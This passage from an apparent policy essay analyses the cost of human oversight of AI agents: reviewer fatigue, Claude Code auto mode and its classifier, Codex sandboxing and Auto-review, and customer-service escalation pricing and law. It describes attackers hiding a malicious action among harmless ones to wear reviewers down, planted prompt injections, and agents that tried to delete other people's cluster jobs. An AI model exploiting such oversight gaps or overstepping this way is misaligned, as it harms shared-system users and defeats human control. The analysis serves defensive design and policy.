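If the programmer earns $90 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each request, her time costs $0.50 per request. Asking her brings a net gain of $1.20 early in the session but none after 50 prompts. The last row uses the six commands that testers blocked and the check allowed. Its gain of six cents doesn't justify 20 seconds of her time on every request, though it might still be worth asking her about a few that the check flags as doubtful.

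By then she may be clicking "approve" in two seconds, which costs only five cents. Even an inattentive review would be worth more than that, so a designer who considers one prompt at a time could keep adding them indefinitely.

That designer would miss the effect of each prompt on later reviews. Suppose the reviewer's detection rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Each prompt then takes 2.4 cents off the value of every later review. A needless prompt at the start of a session, with 50 more to come, therefore removes $1.20 of later protection and uses $0.50 of her time. The same prompt at the end costs only the $0.50, so needless prompts do the most damage early on, when she is fresh and hardly minds them.

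A fixed price of $0.50 per question leaves out that $1.20. At that price, the agent would begin the session by asking about anything with more than a 1 in 3,400 chance of causing the loss. At the full cost of $1.70, it should ask only when the chance is above 1 in 1,000.

Sending a reviewer only the risky requests can greatly increase the share of dangerous ones she catches. If ten requests out of 100 carry all the risk and she sees all 100 in random order, she will catch about 8% of the dangerous ones. If she sees only those ten, she will catch about 16%. This works only if something can identify those ten, and the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor judges of which questions were worth asking.

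These figures are rough. Anthropic gives detection rates for only two stages of a session, so the even decline between them is an assumption. Long sessions might also tire people even when they contain few prompts. If so, removing a prompt would save less than $1.20. Nobody has measured how much attention a lunch break restores.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a fuller model of a tiring reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one until only 20% is left:

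reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the decline starts after the 25th review and ends at the 65th. Turan combined this decline with a program that scored the risk of 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge. When the program escalated all 125, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Escalating even fewer raised that share again, because the program itself let too many dangerous actions through.

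In the model, an attacker can also get a malicious action approved by burying it among harmless ones. If the program escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the chance stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions. All these results depend on the curve Turan assumed. If Anthropic's testers are typical, real reviewers start far below perfect reliability.

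Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of keeping oversight effective now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers and operators should take on more of it. They want operators to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue, and developers to add friction at important moments so that people stop and think. Rotation would add to an operator's wage bill. Friction can have downsides for other people, as it did for Strom's four patients, so it needs its own trial.

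Some users stop reviewing requests. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't be used to estimate how risky that choice is, because people whose agents did no damage had nothing to report. But it reduces the user's detection rate to zero, because she no longer sees any prompts, even those she would have wanted to review.

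### Whether approving almost everything is a mistake

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove it, because careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%.

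Override rates in hospitals have the same weakness. Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate, because clinicians have information about their patients that the software lacks. They could not judge each of the more than a million alerts in their data, so they don't claim that fewer overrides would mean fewer mistakes.

People also have good reasons to read some requests more closely than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently don't approve everything. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described relaxing only after checking the AI's early work: "Once I know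 it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Giving repeated requests less attention can be a sensible use of time. If a request has less than a 1 in 3,400 chance of a $10,000 loss, checking it isn't worth 20 seconds of even a fresh reviewer's time. Herley made the same kind of argument in defense of people who ignored security advice.

The objection defends the habit of approving requests, but that habit can still let a dangerous one through. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The habit may also be reasonable for a programmer but harmful overall, because she saves herself 20 seconds by skimming a request, while the $10,000 loss may fall on her employer or on customers whose records the command deletes.

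The approval rate alone does not show an operator whether its reviewers' approvals are justified. To find out, the operator can have a second person re-examine a sample of the approvals, or plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers stop. The second person's time costs money, and planted requests add to the prompts of reviewers who may already have too many.

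## Who controls the setting in coding agents

A programmer who clicks "approve" all afternoon probably didn't choose how often her coding agent stops to wait for her. At least five decisions affect that, and she makes only the last one. The table lists them, starting with the one she is least likely to notice.

| Place | Who sets the price there | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer | Only how often the model asks |
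| Published rules of conduct | The developer | General wording without figures |
| Product default | The developer | The mode in which a new session starts |
| Managed settings | The operator, such as her employer | Which modes she can and can't choose |
| Her own choices | The end user | Her saved rules, if she remembers saving them |

Training gives a model an implicit threshold for asking a human, and even the developer has to measure it to know what it is. The threshold varied widely across the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. The other four places are easier to inspect.

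### What the developers' rules say about asking

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and train the models on its principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that because pausing takes time, Claude should look for ways to keep working on long tasks, such as asking a question without stopping or making choices that are easy to reverse. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action, when a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The document describes the asking threshold but gives no figures for the delay or for the harm that asking could prevent.

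The Model Spec has no figures either. OpenAI (2025) asked its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one. A model should now check with a user who might, on reflection, regret a request. It should warn her if she seems to be making a mistake, but leave the decision to her.

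The two documents also differ in how they treat people other than the user. Under the constitution, The Decoder reports, Claude should weigh instructions from Anthropic, operators and end users. It should also consider the wellbeing of anyone else it affects, but those people can't instruct it. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" is one of the five values and includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

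However, the October version also changed the rule on controlling side effects so that users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes that an AI model he consulted answered that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The rule matters because side effects often fall on someone other than the user. In the refund case, both documents would give the agent a reason to consider the father before cancelling his seat, but neither indicates how many minutes of his daughter's time are worth spending on the seat.

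Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. When OpenAI tested compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. A permission system, by contrast, can stop a command whatever the model has learned. The price of a human's attention has changed most visibly in the settings of these systems.

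### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as deliberately conservative, but notes that it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. In March 2026, the company introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

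According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no result and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision.

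| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A needless block usually doesn't interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and tries a safer route. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Harmless work would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

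Adding the second stage reduced interruptions but also caused the system to miss more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage removes about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one additional dangerous action. Anthropic made this tradeoff for every user, whether that action would overwrite a hobby project or a hospital's records.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and recommends it to those who would otherwise switch the checks off. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the share of simulated attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier also caught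 far more dangerous commands than people did.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The exception is organisations whose accounts Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, where sessions start with manual approval unless somebody chooses otherwise.

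According to the documentation, auto mode not only changes permissions but also encourages Claude to keep working instead of pausing to check what the user meant, unless her instructions explicitly call for questions. Permission prompts and clarifying questions are both queries, but they prevent different mistakes. A classifier can block a command that deletes a database, but it will probably let the agent spend three hours building the wrong feature. Anthropic's published tests of auto mode measured dangerous actions, not how much work users now have to throw away because Claude guessed wrong about what they meant.

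### The developer's interest in fewer questions

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. Customers who pay by usage spend more when an agent works all night, and Anthropic advertises auto mode as a way to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for the company, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 pm and found three finished pieces of work in the morning.

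Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That figure may partly reflect who switched, since people who already produced a lot of code had the most to gain from fewer prompts.

The incentive is weaker for customers on a flat subscription, because a longer run uses Anthropic's computers without bringing in more money. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers for the extra text that the classifier processes. It has good reason to avoid mistakes, since a customer who loses data may leave. None of this makes the default wrong, but Anthropic gains from fewer questions, and it also chose the default, ran or commissioned most of the tests that support it, and decided what to publish.

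### Codex and its fenced-off area

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies mainly on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent may work freely, to determine when it needs a human's attention. In the default mode that OpenAI described in April 2026, Codex can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits, such as connecting to the internet. A second mode, Full Access, removes both the limits and the requests for approval.

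*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third mode, Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers the requests that would have gone to the user. The paper illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent and passed | 713 |
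| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. At 20 seconds each, that is four hours instead of one minute. The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the kind of work and how the user has configured the sandbox.

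OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the mode leaves the sandbox as it is and only changes who answers requests to go beyond it. Some requests still go to the user. For example, she has to give approval herself before Codex can operate another application on her computer. Even then, she can only decide how to answer, because OpenAI has already decided which requests deserve her attention.

An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, gives some idea of how much the reviewing agent helps. The testers planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the gap between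 the companies comes from the models rather than their permission systems. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review and released newer models.

### What an employer can fix

An operator can override the developer's default. In Claude Code, an administrator can choose the starting mode for the whole organisation, and that choice overrides the preference in an employee's personal settings. Employees can still switch modes during a session, so an administrator who wants to keep them out of auto mode or bypass mode has to disable that mode. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

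Administrators and users can also write rules for particular commands, and each kind of rule implies a price:

- An "allow" rule lets a command run without a prompt, as if a person's attention were worth more than any mistake the command could make.
- An "ask" rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode, as if attention cost nothing.
- A "deny" rule blocks the command, so nobody has to weigh anything.

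Operators can tell the classifier which repositories and services belong to the company, and change the lists of what it should block or excuse. They can't change its instructions for judging whether the user consented to an action. Most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined were in judging consent. In most of these, the classifier recognised the danger but took a vague instruction as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

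Nobody outside Anthropic can change the limits of three and 20 blocks. A bank that wanted a person to check Claude's work after the first block would have to use manual approval or write ask rules for each kind of command it worried about. The limits also have less effect in unattended runs. In March, Anthropic said an unattended run would end when it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

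An administrator who does nothing accepts the developer's default. That may be sensible for a small company with no security staff. But between August and November the starting mode for Enterprise customers changed from manual approval to auto mode, so the policy changed for administrators who had left the setting alone.

### How users had already repriced their attention

Many users had stopped using the old default long before Anthropic changed it. In March, the company reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, though users still rejected 39% of plans.

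Users had also changed their settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules broad enough to be practically equivalent. If those figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command.

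In addition, 62% had either bypassed the checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed, but a few people who start many sessions could account for much of that, so the share of users who work this way could be smaller.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules, so the classifier checks commands that users had chosen to exempt. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. As the new default, auto mode therefore reduces oversight for programmers who used to read every prompt and increases it for those who had allowed everything.

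None of these controls lets a user state how much an interruption bothers her. Users of LookOut, Horvitz's 1999 calendar assistant, could do so by changing the values it used or by directly setting its thresholds for asking and acting. They could also keep the program under manual control and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, so they could see how a setting would work before trusting the program with their calendars.

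Claude Code's users choose between modes and write rules about commands. They can also set limits in plain words, such as telling Claude not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it, and the classifier will block actions that break those limits. Such limits are more precise than a number for dangers users have thought of, but they don't help with other dangers. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the limits, so it can lose one when the software condenses older messages. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

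Designers of coding agents have reasons not to copy LookOut exactly. Horvitz doesn't report how many people changed the values, and most programmers would probably struggle to put a number on a lost hour of concentration. LookOut's mistakes also mostly affected the user's own calendar, whereas a coding agent may be working on a system that hundreds of people share. But a red check mark would suit a coding agent. Before switching to auto mode, a user could see which of the last week's prompts it would have answered differently from her.

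### Whether bypassing the checks reveals what users want

The usage figures invite an argument for asking less. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they choose. Neither company relies on it alone, since both also argue that bypassing the checks is dangerous. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Users could have kept approving each action, but many bypassed the checks or wrote rules to avoid prompts.
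2. They understood what the prompts cost them and what a mistake might cost.
3. People who choose freely and with that understanding pick the option they prefer.
4. The consequences fall mainly on the people who choose.
5. A default that asks less would therefore serve users better.

The usage figures support the opening claim well. Users know better than Anthropic how much a prompt disrupts them. If half of them take the trouble to write rules against prompts, the old default almost certainly undervalued their attention when it prompted them about routine commands.

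It is harder to believe that they had the risks in mind. The option not to ask again appears in the prompt itself, so people see it when they are most tired of prompts. Claude Code now also adds an option to approve a shell command and switch to auto mode in one step. People who choose these options because they are tired accurately show how burdensome the prompts are. But a tired programmer may think very little about the harm a mistake could do, and a rule she saves while tired still applies when she is rested and working on something more important.

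Users also had poor options. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users switching to Full Access when the alternative was Codex's frequent requests for approval. In their sample of 10,000 actions, a programmer who earns $90 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each request would spend $360 of her time on 720 requests. If she bypasses them all, we can infer at most that she expects her reviews to prevent less than $360 of harm. She might still answer the three requests that Auto-review left for the user, which would cost her $1.50.

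The choices people made once they had a better option support this reading. The same Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, had been building a tool that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he dropped it when auto mode came out. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, had wanted the speed of bypassing the checks but chose auto mode because it offered more protection. Vorwerck interviewed satisfied customers, so their stories can't show how common this is, but they do show that at least some people who wanted fewer questions still wanted some.

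The argument also doesn't easily account for users who never changed their settings. If starting a session with checks bypassed shows a preference against prompts, then the other 75% of sessions should show a preference for some kind of check. But many of those users may never have opened the settings. Likewise, a session that starts in auto mode today reflects Anthropic's choice, unless the user compared the modes and decided to stay.

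A user's choice of setting can harm other people, so the weakest claim is that the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, though it might belong to somebody else. In another, an agent tried to stop work across roughly 2,000 parts of a shared system and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocks actions like these, and its default rules specially protect resources the agent didn't create. Bypassing the checks removes most of that protection for everybody who shares the system.

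Some users do take other people into account. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both give more of their own attention when someone else would bear the mistake, as a designer who considered the effects on everyone would want.

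A user can choose to bypass permission checks without any such thought. The first time she starts Claude Code in that mode, she sees a warning and a request to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without those checks. She can accept that responsibility for herself, but her colleague with the similarly named job never sees the warning.

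## The operator's wage bill and the customer's wait

A programmer can usually change some of her coding agent's settings, but a passenger arguing with an airline's refund agent can't. The airline controls those settings, and it has to pay a clerk every time the agent escalates. Customer-service managers track this expense with the containment rate, the share of contacts that close without a human. If 1,000 passengers write in and clerks deal with 250 of them, the rate is 75%. A higher rate means a smaller wage bill, so managers are tempted to aim for one.

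### How a containment target sets a price

Suppose the airline's 1,000 weekly contacts look like this, with invented figures.

| Kind of contact | Number | Average loss to the airline that a clerk's review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stranded, or about to miss a flight | 100 | $25 |
| Disputed refunds | 150 | $8 |
| Complaints about seats and bags | 250 | $3 |
| Routine questions | 500 | $0.10 |

If a review costs $4 in wages, the airline should escalate the first two groups, which gives a containment rate of 75%. If a manager sets a target of 80% instead, only 200 contacts can reach a clerk, and 50 disputed refunds go without a review that would have saved the airline $8 each. The agent then behaves as if a review cost $8, though it still costs $4 in wages. With a target of 95%, half of the stranded passengers never reach a clerk, and the implied price rises to $25.

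A fixed target also makes a clerk's attention most expensive when passengers need it most. If a storm raises the number of stranded passengers to 300 out of 1,000, the 80% target leaves 100 of them with the agent, again at an implied price of $25.

### When silence counts as a solution

The containment rate doesn't distinguish between contacts that close because the agent solved the problem and those that close because the customer gave up. The difference now affects billing, because some developers charge for each conversation their agent resolves.

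One of them is Fin, formerly called Intercom, which Salesforce agreed in June to buy for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Its agent, also called Fin, costs the operator $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped", and "assumed" if she leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the company removes the charge.

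Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its own Help Agent, which went on sale in July 2026. Prasad Raje, a senior product executive there, gave the definition to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts as resolved if it meets all of these conditions:

- The customer and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
- The customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
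- The session ends without the customer escalating to a human, or her final feedback is explicitly positive.

Salesforce can also charge when a customer goes silent for two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. In its launch announcement, it promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's definition that applies only if the customer says so before leaving. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why the customer left.

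That is a fair point, since many satisfied people also close the window without saying anything, and a vendor that charged only for confirmed resolutions would often go unpaid for problems it had solved. Raje adds that fixed rules keep disputes to a minimum, and that Salesforce can supply transcripts to help settle them. But under these rules, a resolution rate can include people who gave up. Salesforce reports that its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site and resolved 70% of them, or about 3 million, but it does not give the share that customers confirmed.

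Some operators have Fin collect details, such as an email address, before it passes a customer to a person. Sher explains that if a customer asks for a person and then stops replying at that step, the conversation can still count as resolved under Fin's terms, and the operator pays. On the phone, by contrast, Intercom doesn't charge when a caller asks for a person or hangs up during the transfer.

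An operator can check how accurate a resolution rate is. Info-Tech, a research firm, advises buyers to measure for themselves how often customers come back, whether they completed what they came to do, and how much correction work follows. For example, if 100 of 700 "resolved" passengers phone the airline the next day, the agent has settled at most 600 cases.

### What the vendor earns from one conversation

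Take the passenger with the $100 legroom claim. The table shows what the airline would pay each vendor, depending on how the conversation ends.

| How it ends | Fin | Help Agent |
|---|---|---|
| She says the answer helped | $0.99 | $2 |
| The agent refuses and she goes silent | $0.99 | $2 |
| The agent asks her a question and she goes silent | $0 | $2, after enough messages |
| She asks for a person and a clerk takes over | $0 | $0, unless her final feedback is positive |
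| The airline's own procedure sends her to a clerk | $0.99 | $0, unless her final feedback is positive |

In this conversation, Fin's vendor earns $0.99 if the passenger accepts the refusal or gives up, and nothing if Fin escalates at her request. The vendor earns the same amount whether or not the refusal is right, except that a wrongly refused passenger is more likely to come back. Even then, the vendor refunds the airline only if she returns to the same conversation instead of phoning.

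Suppose another attempt to persuade her would cost the vendor five cents in computing. The attempt pays for itself if it raises the chance of a fee by a little over five percentage points. This calculation leaves out the customer's time. If the attempt takes three minutes of it, that time is worth $1.09 at the US transport department's rate of $21.80 an hour, which is more than the whole fee.

Paying per resolution gives the operator a reason to escalate more often, while it gives the vendor a reason to escalate less often. Before the fee, and counting only its own costs, the airline saved $2 on average by refusing the customer at 90% confidence instead of paying for a clerk's review. If she then goes quiet, Help Agent's fee cancels that saving. The confidence level below which the airline should ask a clerk therefore rises from 80% to 90%, or to about 85% with Fin's smaller fee.

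The outcome depends on who controls the settings. Operators write the escalation rules, but vendors build the default behaviour, including how the agent detects frustration. Nothing in the published terms suggests that either vendor tunes its agent to avoid passing customers to a human, and one that did would risk losing the airline's business. Fin's agent escalates by default when it detects frustration, and the vendor then forgoes its fee.

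Other ways of charging create different incentives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists a flat price of $2 per conversation, or credits at $500 per 100,000. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets a standard action, such as looking up an order, at 20 credits, or ten cents. The following figures are for a conversation with five agent actions.

| Method of charging | Customer goes silent | Clerk takes over | Vendor's loss from escalating |
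|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $0.50 | $0.50 | None, apart from further actions |
| Per conversation | $2 | $2 | None |
| Per resolution | $2 | $0 | $2 |

A vendor paid a flat fee per conversation earns the same $2 whether or not the agent escalates, but it also earns $2 when the agent solves nothing. Per-resolution pricing fixes that problem but gives the vendor a reason to avoid escalation.

Intercom has removed part of the bias by charging for some of Fin's hand-overs. It explained that its old metric recognised value only when no human was involved, even if the agent had done most of the work before passing the case on for confirmation. Intercom now charges $0.99 for a hand-over that the operator has written into a procedure, the same as for a resolution. If the operator puts the rule in its general escalation settings instead, the hand-over is free. An airline that sends 10,000 disputes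 a year to its clerks would therefore pay $9,900 for those hand-overs under a procedure and nothing under the general settings. The bias remains when the customer herself asks for a person.

### Customers who want a person

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how hard it is for customers to reach a human agent. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells survey software, polled more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

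Gartner's respondents described a fear, and they answered before today's agents existed. Qualtrics asked about benefits, but a customer who gets no benefit from an agent can still reach a clerk within a minute. Neither figure measures how many people tried to reach a person and failed. That number could be drawn from the operators' logs, but a customer who gives up may be logged as resolved.

The payments company Klarna is the best-known operator to have resumed hiring customer-service staff after giving much of their work to AI. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff and cutting the time customers needed to finish an errand from 11 minutes to under two. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight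 and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. In the terms used here, it had set the price of its staff's attention too high, and it lowered that price voluntarily because it expected poor service to hurt the business. An operator whose customers can't easily leave has less reason to do the same.

### Spain's three minutes

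Legislators can also set the price. Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), covers companies of any size that provide basic services, including airlines, railways, and energy and water suppliers. It also covers other companies selling to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules.

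A company may use chatbots, but not as the only way to get help. The customer can ask for a person at any point from the start of the conversation, and the person must answer in real time. A customer who is dissatisfied with that person can ask for a supervisor. The company may not disconnect a customer because the wait has become too long.

The central rule requires companies to ensure that 95% of requests for a person "sean atendidas, de media" (are answered, on average) in under three minutes. This could mean that 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, or only that the average wait within that 95% must be below three minutes. On the second reading, if 90 out of 100 customers waited two minutes each and five more waited 20 minutes each, the company would still comply.

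If a complaint is incomplete, the law also requires the company to give the customer at least ten working days to supply what is missing. If the customer doesn't reply in that time, the company may treat the matter as resolved. It can't close a case just because its own deadline has passed, and if it blames the customer for a delay, it must prove it. Help Agent's two-hour rule is for billing, not for closing complaints, but an airline that used it for both would be breaking the law in Spain.

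When a customer asks for a person, these rules override the agent's asking threshold and require it to escalate, however confident it is. They don't help a passenger who believes a wrong refusal and never asks.

The law took effect on 28 December 2025. Its preamble mentions six months for companies to adapt, but the binding provision gives them twelve. *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) confirms that the period ends on 28 December 2026, so it is too early to know how the limit works in practice. Annual audits will have to check the companies' measurements of their own service and should eventually produce better evidence than the surveys.

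### The American bill

Congress has passed no such law. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, is the main federal proposal. A company using AI for customer service would have to say so at the start of each communication and tell customers they can ask for a human. It would have to transfer customers who ask "immediately" to a human in the United States. Companies would certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, whether they had complied.

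Unlike the Spanish law, the bill sets no limit in minutes. An immediate transfer into a 40-minute queue might satisfy its wording, although the commission could close that gap in the detailed regulations it would write.

The bill is also meant to protect jobs. Employers that moved call centres abroad would go on a public list and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. These two aims conflict. A passenger disputing a refund needs someone with the authority to decide, and that person could be in Manila. If a review costs an airline $4 with an American clerk and $1 with a foreign one, the bill would quadruple the cost of each transfer for an airline with staff abroad, and give it a stronger reason to discourage passengers from asking for one.

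In June 2026 the Senate bill was still in committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. So was the House version, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4954 (119th) Bill Overview*. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Faster answers and dearer tickets

Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts have warned the bill could create more problems than it solves. There is good reason to be wary of such laws, because automated answers save customers time and companies money, and customers would probably pay for the extra staff.

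Klarna's figures show how large the saving in time can be. Suppose everyone used to spend 11 minutes with a person, and an agent now settles 70% of cases in two minutes. If the other 30% spend two minutes with the agent and then 11 with a person, the average falls to 5.3 minutes. A right to a human preserves that saving, since people who are happy with the agent's answer won't ask for one. Now suppose the operator makes the 30% argue for 15 more minutes before it lets them through. The operator could still truthfully advertise an average of 9.8 minutes, which is better than before, even though those customers each spend 28 minutes.

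Staffing also costs money, and a standard queueing formula can estimate roughly how much. This example assumes that 60 passengers an hour ask for a person at random moments, each case takes a clerk eight minutes on average, and clerks earn $30 an hour.

| Clerks on duty | Average wait | Answered within three minutes | Wages per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.2 minutes | 55% | $4.50 |
| 10 | 1.6 minutes | 81% | $5.00 |
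| 11 | 0.7 minutes | 92% | $5.50 |
| 12 | 0.3 minutes | 97% | $6.00 |

The airline needs 10 clerks under the looser reading of the Spanish limit and 12 under the stricter one, and those 12 would be idle for a third of their time.

The tenth clerk adds 50 cents to the cost of each request and saves each passenger 3.6 minutes. At the transport department's doubled rate for waiting, that time is worth $2.61, so passengers as a group would gain even if the airline passed on the whole cost. The eleventh and twelfth clerks together add $1 per request and save about 99 cents' worth of waiting. In this example, the looser limit is clearly worth having, and the stricter one roughly breaks even. An airline that counted only its own costs might hire none of the three.

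The objection is much stronger where few people call. If the airline received six requests an hour instead of 60, it would need three clerks to meet the stricter limit, at a cost of $15 per request. Small companies have this problem all day, which is a good reason to exempt them, as Spain does outside the basic services. Large companies also have it at night. Spanish law requires customer service during a company's business hours, which for online sales are the hours when customers can buy, so an airline that sells tickets at 3 am would have to staff its service then.

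Calling people back would be cheaper, because the airline could deal with the night's less urgent disputes in the morning. Passengers could also sleep instead of waiting on the phone. The Spanish law allows a callback later the same working day, but only for a customer who has already spoken to one person and wants that person's supervisor.

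## Costs to people who never chose the agent

Spain's law protects customers who ask to speak to a person at a company, but an agent can also take up the time of people who aren't customers. Suppose the airline's agent has doubts about the blurred hotel receipt from March. If it emails the hotel instead of escalating to the refunds clerk, the airline saves its clerk's time, but the hotel pays a receptionist to spend ten minutes looking up the booking.

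Those ten minutes are a third-party attention cost, the time and effort that an agent's work takes from a third party such as the receptionist. An error cost is the harm done by a mistake. If the refund agent mistakenly cancels the father's seat, the lost seat is an error cost, and the two hours he spends at the ticket desk getting it back are a third-party attention cost. The receptionist loses ten minutes even though nobody has made a mistake. An end user can sometimes change a setting, or at least complain to a company that wants to keep them as a customer, but the receptionist has no such options, and the airline has no reason to record the time she loses.

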